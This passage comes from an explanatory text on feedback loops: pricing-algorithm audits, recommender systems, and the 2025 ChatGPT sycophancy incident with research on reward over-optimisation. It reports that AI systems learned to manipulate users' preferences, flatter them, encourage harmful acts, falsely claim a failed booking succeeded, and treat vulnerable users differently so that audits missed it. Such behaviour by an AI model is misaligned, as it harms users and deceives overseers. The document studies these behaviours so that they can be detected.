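Hartline and colleagues therefore give the seller the benefit of the doubt. The regulator sets a range of possible costs, calculates the calibrated regret for each and takes the lowest value, called the *plausible* calibrated regret. If the regulator knows that a phone case costs between €1.50 and €2.50, the lowest value is €0.75 a day, which corresponds to a cost of €2.50. If the range is €1 to €4, the plausible regret is zero and the overpricing goes undetected.

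The 2025 paper found the same problem with Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices in simulation. The audit correctly showed high regret when the assumed cost range was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. A regulator may therefore need to examine invoices or typical industry costs before using the test.

### What the seller has to log

The shop's records show only what it sold at the price it charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the 2024 audit needs three things for every round:

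- the probability with which the program would have chosen each price
- the price it actually posted
- the number of items it sold

The estimate uses the same idea as importance sampling in the sepsis study. If the program charges €5 in a tenth of rounds and sells 9 cases each time, the auditor counts 90 cases for each of those rounds and zero for the others. The average is 9, the correct figure for €5. This works only if the program gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt an existing algorithm by adding a small share of random prices, which slightly reduces profit. The regulator must also be able to verify that the program drew its prices from the logged probabilities, which cryptography makes possible.

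The seller passes if its estimated plausible regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target level. A seller that rarely tries other prices has a large margin of error, so it can't pass by providing too little data.

The amount of data the test needs could be a serious obstacle. Suppose there are only three price levels, each chosen with a probability of at least 1% in every round. The paper's formula guarantees a margin of error of 5% of the highest price, with 95% confidence, after about 430 million rounds. Raising the minimum probability to 10% reduces this to about 5 million, but the seller might have to set 30% of its prices at random. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues list developing tests that need less data as a goal for future work.

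The 2025 version drops the requirement that every price must have some chance of being charged, since a shop may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring €2.99 to €3.00. For prices the shop never charges, the new test assumes the sales that would make the shop's regret highest while still fitting the data. Suppose the phone shop had sold 10 cases at €4 and 6 at €6 on busy days but never tried €5. An auditor who assumes that sales don't rise with price would know only that the shop would have sold between 6 and 10 cases at €5. The *pessimistic* figure is 10, which would mean a profit of €30, or €6 more than the shop made by charging €6. The shop can still pass if its regret is low on this assumption, but leaving gaps in the data doesn't help it.

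Sellers may also be unable or unwilling to provide exact probabilities. If a program changes its prices slowly, an auditor can approximate the probabilities from how often it charged each price over a suitable period. Either version of the test covers only one period of trading, so passing doesn't show how the program will behave against future rivals.

### Competition law

The law treats shared pricing software and independent learning differently. If competing firms give their data to the same software company and follow its recommendations, the company can coordinate their prices, which lawyers call *hub-and-spoke* collusion. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that using software did not protect the scheme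 from antitrust law. San Francisco went further and banned the use of algorithms to set rents.

Independent learning was much harder to prosecute. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions. Hartline and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that US courts generally required an express agreement between firms. In 1993, the Supreme Court had described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts could infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, but they needed evidence beyond similar prices that the firms had not acted independently.

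These accounts predate any decisions and statutes of 2025 and 2026, and were published while several lawsuits over shared software were still pending. A company should therefore check the current rules where it operates.

The courts were cautious partly because they lacked a workable remedy. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that it was nearly impossible to devise an enforceable one, because a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. A regret audit could provide a remedy for algorithms, since sellers can meet its standard whatever their rivals do. Hartline and colleagues propose making it a violation to fail the audit. Regulators would still have to investigate costs case by case, because a seller could otherwise pass by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are.

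## Recommender systems that change their users and their data

A *recommender system* chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees, and in what order. It learns from what users click, much as a pricing program learns from what customers buy. Gilbert and colleagues note that by 2018, more than 70% of views on YouTube came from recommendations.

Users can click only on what they see. If a site ranks items by past clicks, the items at the top collect more clicks, and those clicks train the next ranking. This is similar to training language models on generated text, except that the loop includes people's choices. A model may predict clicks accurately on held-out data and still be wrong about what users would have chosen from a different ranking. The loop can also change users' tastes, since people may come to like what they often see.

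### Two equally good videos

Suppose a site has two videos that people like equally. Each starts with one click, and the site shows them in proportion to their clicks so far. To keep things simple, users click on whichever video they see. The first click makes the score 2–1 or 1–2, and the leader then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next click. The possible scores after two clicks are:

- 3–1, with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓
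- 2–2, with probability ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓
- 1–3, with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓

After any number of clicks, every possible split between the two videos is equally likely. In the long run, the first video's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It ends above 80% in a fifth of runs and below 20% in another fifth, so one of the videos gets more than 80% of the clicks in 40% of runs. Someone looking at the final totals would see a stable favourite with millions of clicks and could not tell from them that early luck had decided it.

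Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If the two videos start with $a$ and $b$ clicks, the first video's long-run share of clicks, $x$, follows a beta distribution with density proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. The chance that either video ends up with more than 80% of the clicks is 40% if each starts with one click, but about 0.3% if each starts with ten.

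*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses urns to model a police officer who patrols one of two areas each day, choosing between them in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. If the areas have equal crime rates, early records determine the long-run split of patrols. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the officer eventually patrols only the second.

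The same happens to two videos with click rates of 10% and 11%, but very slowly. If both start with one click, then in about a fifth of runs the 10% video is still ahead after a million clicks.

Crimes that residents report help correct the police data, because they don't depend on where the officer went. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area should get 48% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if reported crimes have half the weight in the data, 38% if they have a tenth, and 9% if they have a hundredth. For a video site, clicks from searches could play a similar role.

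A site can also divide clicks by showings. A video with 80 clicks from 800 showings and one with 20 clicks from 200 both have a click rate of 10%. This removes the advantage of being shown more often, provided the site keeps showing both videos. It doesn't help if seeing a video changes how much people like videos of that kind.

### Accurate predictions that the site made true

The first section introduced performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data that arrive afterwards. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a site that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

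The question of whether a published prediction can come true is much older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts were impossible because publishing them would change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. Let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome that follows from publishing the prediction $\hat{y}$, with both between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, at least one prediction satisfies

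$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

The proof is that the curve of $R$ starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal line $y = \hat{y}$ somewhere. A prediction at that point comes true.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a modern version of this result. Accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but they are often undesirable. Suppose viewers click on a video 10% of the time when it is at the bottom of the page and 30% of the time when it is at the top. The site puts a video at the top if the predicted click rate is above 20%. Predictions of 10% and 30% would both come true, so the site can't use an accuracy test to determine which one serves viewers better.

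Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under conditions that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state exactly. Let $\epsilon$ limit how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ how strongly its gradient responds to the data. If $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is a single stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

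$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS} \rVert$$

In the milder traffic example from the first section, the ratio in brackets is 0.5, so ten rounds reduce the distance to about 0.1% of its initial size. The theorem applies only when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and the losses of large neural networks generally don't.

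### Why a recommender might change its users' tastes

A recommender that optimizes for more than the next click can gain by changing what a user likes. Suppose a woman clicks on 30% of posts from her own political side. If the app first shows her ten posts from the other side, she clicks on only one, but they annoy her so much that she then clicks on 60% of posts from her own side. Over 30 posts, the app can expect 9 clicks if it shows her only posts from her own side, and 13 if it starts with the ten from the other side. A system trained to get the next click isn't rewarded for giving up those early clicks, but a reinforcement learning system with a long horizon might learn to give them up.

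Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because strong tastes produce more clicks than mild ones. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that large social media sites still relied mainly on static models, though Google was working towards recommenders trained with RL.

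### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a situation much like the example above. Their recommender used Q-learning, the method from the pricing experiments, to choose 30 posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources for each of five simulated users. They programmed the users to click more on their own side's posts after seeing posts from the other side.

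With left-wing users, the recommender typically spent the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed mainly right-wing posts for about another quarter, and mainly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not change the centrist's tastes. The same pattern appeared with simulated users that were not used in training.

A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward by choosing at random for ten posts and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this worrying because Q-learning kept finding the manipulative strategy even though other strategies earned about as much reward. But the simple recommender also showed opposing posts during its random phase, so its success doesn't prove that provoking users was useless.

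Short-sighted systems can learn to influence their future data too. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test in which an agent chooses at each step to "cooperate", which lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, or to "defect". Q-learning with a discount factor of zero is trained only for immediate reward, so it should defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it credited its current cooperation with reward that came from cooperating one step earlier.

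Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate.

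A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement may be selecting in a similar way, even if each one only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by rotating the models among copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

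Carroll and colleagues tried to measure and limit how much recommenders change users' preferences. They represented a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$, with engagement equal to $u_t^\top x_t$. To judge a recommender, they also calculated how much engagement the same items would have received under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed.

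| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with all three measures as its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted recommender, but mainly by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its choices had no value when judged by users' original tastes. Adding the other two measures to the reward largely solved this problem but reduced RL's engagement by 30%.

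A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated click records. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the unrestricted RL system's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. A random feed is also a questionable baseline for how preferences change naturally, because it influences people too.

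In all three simulations, the researchers programmed the users' tastes to change in response to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulating users would increase the RL system's reward. The results are good evidence that some learning algorithms will exploit such an effect if it exists. The simulations can't measure how large the effect is in real people, who also talk to friends, follow the news and stop using apps they dislike.

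### Three ways to audit a feed

An auditor can create *scripted accounts*, which follow a fixed program of watching and clicking. If two new accounts differ in only one habit, any difference in their recommendations beyond random variation shows how the system reacts to that habit. Because the accounts' behavior is fixed in advance, this method can't measure how recommendations affect people.

This gap mattered in the debate over YouTube "rabbit holes", in which recommendations supposedly led viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recount in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later research found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A script that clicks on every recommendation can find a path to such a channel, but this doesn't show that many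 people take it.

In *data donation*, real people install a browser extension or hand over their viewing history. This shows the auditor what they saw and clicked, for months if they stay in the study. However, volunteers may not be typical users, and their records don't show what would have happened with another ranking. If volunteers see more political posts in October than in June, the cause could be the algorithm, an approaching election or their own growing interest.

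A *randomised experiment* assigns people to different feeds by chance, much as a drug trial assigns treatments. Platforms run such experiments routinely, and outsiders can run them too if a platform lets its users choose between feeds.

### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli and colleagues combined data donation with a comparison feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, while the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen the algorithm's selection beforehand.

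The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones in standard deviations (SD). If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD means the average tweet chosen by the algorithm scores higher than about 59% of the newest tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
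| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, but the survey showed that readers didn't want the political tweets it picked. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tweets instead, which suggests that the participants' biases didn't produce the main findings.

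Ranking by what users say they want also has a drawback. When the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

The audit measured each feed at one moment, so it can't show whether readers' dislike of the other side lasts or grows. The comparison feed, a list of the newest tweets from followed accounts, also reflects past recommendations, because people find new accounts to follow through the algorithm. People who tweet may also have already learned to write what the algorithm promotes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge both limits, which mean the algorithm's long-term effect could be larger than the differences in the table.

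### Switching an algorithm off and on

The best-known experiments on lasting effects found no change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues report that this study found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. A companion study of reshared posts found that they spread political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs.

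In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

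The difference seems to come from the accounts people follow. According to a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and users who began following such accounts kept seeing them after the algorithm was off. This could also explain the null results at Meta, where users had already spent years with the algorithm. But we can't be sure it is the whole explanation, because the two studies covered different platforms and years. People who already used X's chronological feed may also have been unusual, so part of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could come from who was in each group.

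The effects on opinions were small, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, one of the researchers told PsyPost (2026). The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with. Many people use a platform for years, much longer than the seven-week experiment, but we can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying by the number of weeks, since the effect may level off.

Small effects also make null results hard to interpret. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. With 500 in each group, the margin of error is about 0.12 SD, so a study that size could easily miss an effect of the size found on X.

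Large experiments on individual users still miss part of the feedback loop, because people who post have no reason to change what they write when only a few thousand users get a different feed. Milli and colleagues note that the Meta study couldn't measure such effects. Randomising whole communities, as the vasopressin trial did with hospitals, could capture some of them, though on a global platform people in different groups would still read each other's posts.

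### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for such harms themselves. At least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect, these companies must assess the *systemic risks* of their services, such as risks to elections, public health and children, and how their recommender systems contribute to each. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, and must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

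Each of these companies has to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors gave a separate opinion on each of the Act's obligations, which could be positive, positive with comments or negative. They largely examined documents, internal controls and whether required features existed. For risk assessments, they checked how the company had reached its conclusions more than they measured its feed's effects on users.

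The Act doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough, so auditors and companies can disagree about the criteria, as in the COMPAS dispute. The Integrity Institute's *On Risk Assessment and Mitigation for Algorithmic Systems* proposes what platforms' risk assessments, audits and mitigation plans should include. Vadlamani and colleagues see no good benchmarks yet for auditing how people and AI systems influence each other.

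Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, the site's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not the effects of the feed. In January 2026, the Commission widened its investigation of how X had handled the risks of its recommender system. In February, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations. That finding is not a decision, and both cases may have progressed since.

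### Detecting a loop over time

| Method | What it compares | Can it detect a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Recommendations after different clicks | Only the step from clicks to recommendations |
| Donated feeds, collected once | Two rankings at one moment | No |
| Donated data over months | The same people at different times | It can show a change, but not the cause |
| Randomised feeds for individuals | People with different rankings | Yes, for those people, if it lasts long enough |
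| Randomised feeds for communities | Groups with different rankings | Yes, including some changes in what people post |
| Yearly audit under the Digital Services Act | A company's conduct with its legal duties | Only if the auditor also requires one of the tests above |

The most informative practical test would be for a platform to keep a small random group of users on a fixed, simple ranking for a year or more and compare them regularly with everyone else. Suppose that in the first month, political posts make up 10% of clicks in the fixed group and 12% among other users. If the gap is still 2 percentage points a year later, the algorithm has had a one-off effect, but if it has grown to 9 points, the effect is building up. Outside events such as an election would affect both groups, as with the bank's random sample of loan applicants in the first section. The auditor would also need the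 platform's records of what it showed each user, and should ask users directly about their opinions, since clicks alone don't reveal them.

This group should consist of new users, assigned on the day they join. Long-standing users already follow accounts that the algorithm suggested, and the X experiment indicates that those accounts can keep influencing them after the algorithm is switched off.

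## A ChatGPT update that flattered users, and how updates can be reviewed

Users' ratings of a chatbot's replies, like clicks on recommendations, don't show whether the user benefited. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The accounts are unusually detailed for the industry, but they are the company's own version of events and include no test scores.

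Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It was sometimes dangerous. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

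### What changed in training

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this explanation relatively thin. He was much happier with OpenAI's second account, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

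That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the reinforcement learning stage of an update combines several reward signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

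Suppose, for example, that an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval could therefore pass separate tests but together produce a model that flatters users.

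### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, not on ordinary users who want praise for a bad idea.

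The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, so the test partly measured what the update had been trained to increase. If flattery earns good ratings, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

The best warning came from expert testers on OpenAI's staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

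The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

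OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the April update, so restoring the old version removed only part of the problem.

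### Pushing a reward too far

Developers can't ask people to judge every reply during training, so they usually collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a *reward model* to predict which reply people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality the score is meant to measure. Language models that cheat on automatically graded tasks exploit a similar gap between score and quality.

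Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They measured how far training had moved a model by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$:

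$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is a reply. If the trained model always gives a reply that the original gave one time in 50, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or 3.9. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score after reinforcement learning fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The original model scores zero by definition. To find the peak, we set the derivative, $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, to zero, which gives

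$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

For illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. These values are invented, but they give the shape that Gao and colleagues found:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Stopping at a distance of 2 gives 81% of the best possible improvement. Continuing to a distance of 8 loses a quarter of that maximum, although the proxy score would normally keep rising. A developer who follows only the proxy score therefore cannot tell when to stop.

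Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks one. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting existing data.

### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose true quality varies between replies with a variance of 4, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A reply that scores 5 points above the mean then has an expected true quality 4 points above the mean. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore improves quality by less than the scores rise, but it still improves quality.

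Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because training produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models were less prone to this, as were those trained on more comparisons, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

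The usual precaution is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the true quality reached at a given distance from the original model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

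More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support within a KL budget of $K$. Roughly,

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 13.8, which increases the achievable gain by only 22% and the sensible KL budget by 50%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. These experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

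We can't tell whether the April update had passed the peak of such a curve, because OpenAI did not publish the measurements. Users may also have given a thumbs-up to flattery, in which case even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery from the start. These experiments leave out this simpler explanation because Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, though they acknowledge that real labels can differ from what people actually want.

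One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this $k$ times would add $\beta d \ln k$ to true quality, on the optimistic assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. In the example above, four rounds would raise quality at a distance of 8 from 1.35 to 5.78. But if the raters enjoy flattery, their fresh ratings would teach the new reward model to reward flattery too.

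### Training on ratings from simulated users

Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported a more extreme version of it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and the researchers trained it on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

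Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the chatbot learned to give it. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked the flight, since the user couldn't see the error. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to travel.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users, and average ratings would look normal. A better test would include invented users with known vulnerabilities and compare the replies they get with those given to other users.

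Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. A sycophancy test of the kind OpenAI promised may therefore miss some models that flatter users.

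This is weaker evidence about real products because the users were simulated. Some users' descriptions said fairly openly that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real people give less obvious clues. The researchers accept that the ratings don't represent most users, but argue that a small gullible minority would be enough to cause the problem. Their 2% experiment supports this for the simulation.

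Language models continued to flatter users after the update was withdrawn. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher in quality. This is strong evidence that users in a trial can prefer a model that gives worse advice.

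The measured rate of flattery depends on how it is defined. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. In about three quarters of those, the challenge led the model to a correct answer. In the rest, which made up 15% of all cases and are more worrying, it led the model to a wrong one. An auditor should therefore score agreement with true and false claims separately.

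### Reward Reports

A review of an update can also start from its objective. The Reward Reports proposed by Gilbert and colleagues are documents in which developers state what a system optimises, what could go wrong and what would make them reconsider. The 2023 version has 26 fields in six sections:

- System details, such as who deploys it and when
- Optimisation intent, including the performance measures, the *oversight metrics* (measures that people watch but the system is not rewarded for) and known ways of gaming the reward
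- Institutional interface, including who is affected and how they can contest a decision
- Implementation, including how the reward is measured and how data flows back into training
- Evaluation, including how far offline tests can predict behaviour in use
- Maintenance, which covers the schedule for revising the report, the events that trigger an early revision, and a change log

The change log is the main difference from a *model card*, a more common document that describes a trained model and its recommended uses. Each entry should give the change, the reason for it, and the earlier assumption that proved wrong. In an example about an imagined traffic-control system on a Californian motorway, one entry records that the developers had set the planning horizon too short and lengthened it from 500 to 800 metres.

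The fields follow the three kinds of feedback that the first section illustrated with a thermostat. For a chatbot, control feedback means that each reply depends on the conversation so far. Behavioural feedback is retraining on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback occurs when people change what they use the chatbot for. The reward normally leaves out exogenous feedback, so Gilbert and colleagues want developers to revisit their assumptions after release.

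All three kinds of feedback seem to have played a part in April 2025. OpenAI says that memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is an example of control feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was behavioural feedback. The company also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery does more damage in such conversations than in routine tasks such as reformatting a spreadsheet.

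### The BlenderBot 3 example

The fullest example report for a chatbot covers BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. The researchers wrote the report from public documents and correspondence with Meta's designers. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it, such as "Off Topic or Ignoring Me". A classifier was meant to filter out feedback from users who were deliberately misleading the system.

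The report notes that few people rate anything, a problem that also applies to ChatGPT. Users reacted positively to about 4% of messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. Ratings this sparse can mislead even when they are all sincere. Suppose 70% of users dislike flattery but only 1% of them press thumbs-down, while 5% of the other 30% press thumbs-up. About two thirds of the votes will then favour flattery.

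Paid reviewers who judged a sample of the same messages agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but often disagreed about the reason for a dislike. They were less likely than users to call a message rude. The comparison shows roughly how far the two sources of feedback can replace each other.

Other parts of the report are less informative. The field for how Meta measured the reward is blank. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model or which events would prompt it to, and by January 2023 there were no updates to record. An outsider can use these gaps to decide what to ask the developer, but the example doesn't show whether a Reward Report would catch a bad update.

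### Would a Reward Report have stopped the April update?

| Field | Facts in April 2025 | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | Thumbs ratings were a reward and also a trial measure | High: exposes the overlap |
| Oversight metrics | No release test tracked sycophancy | High: exposes the gap |
| Known failures | OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time | High, if someone had to respond |
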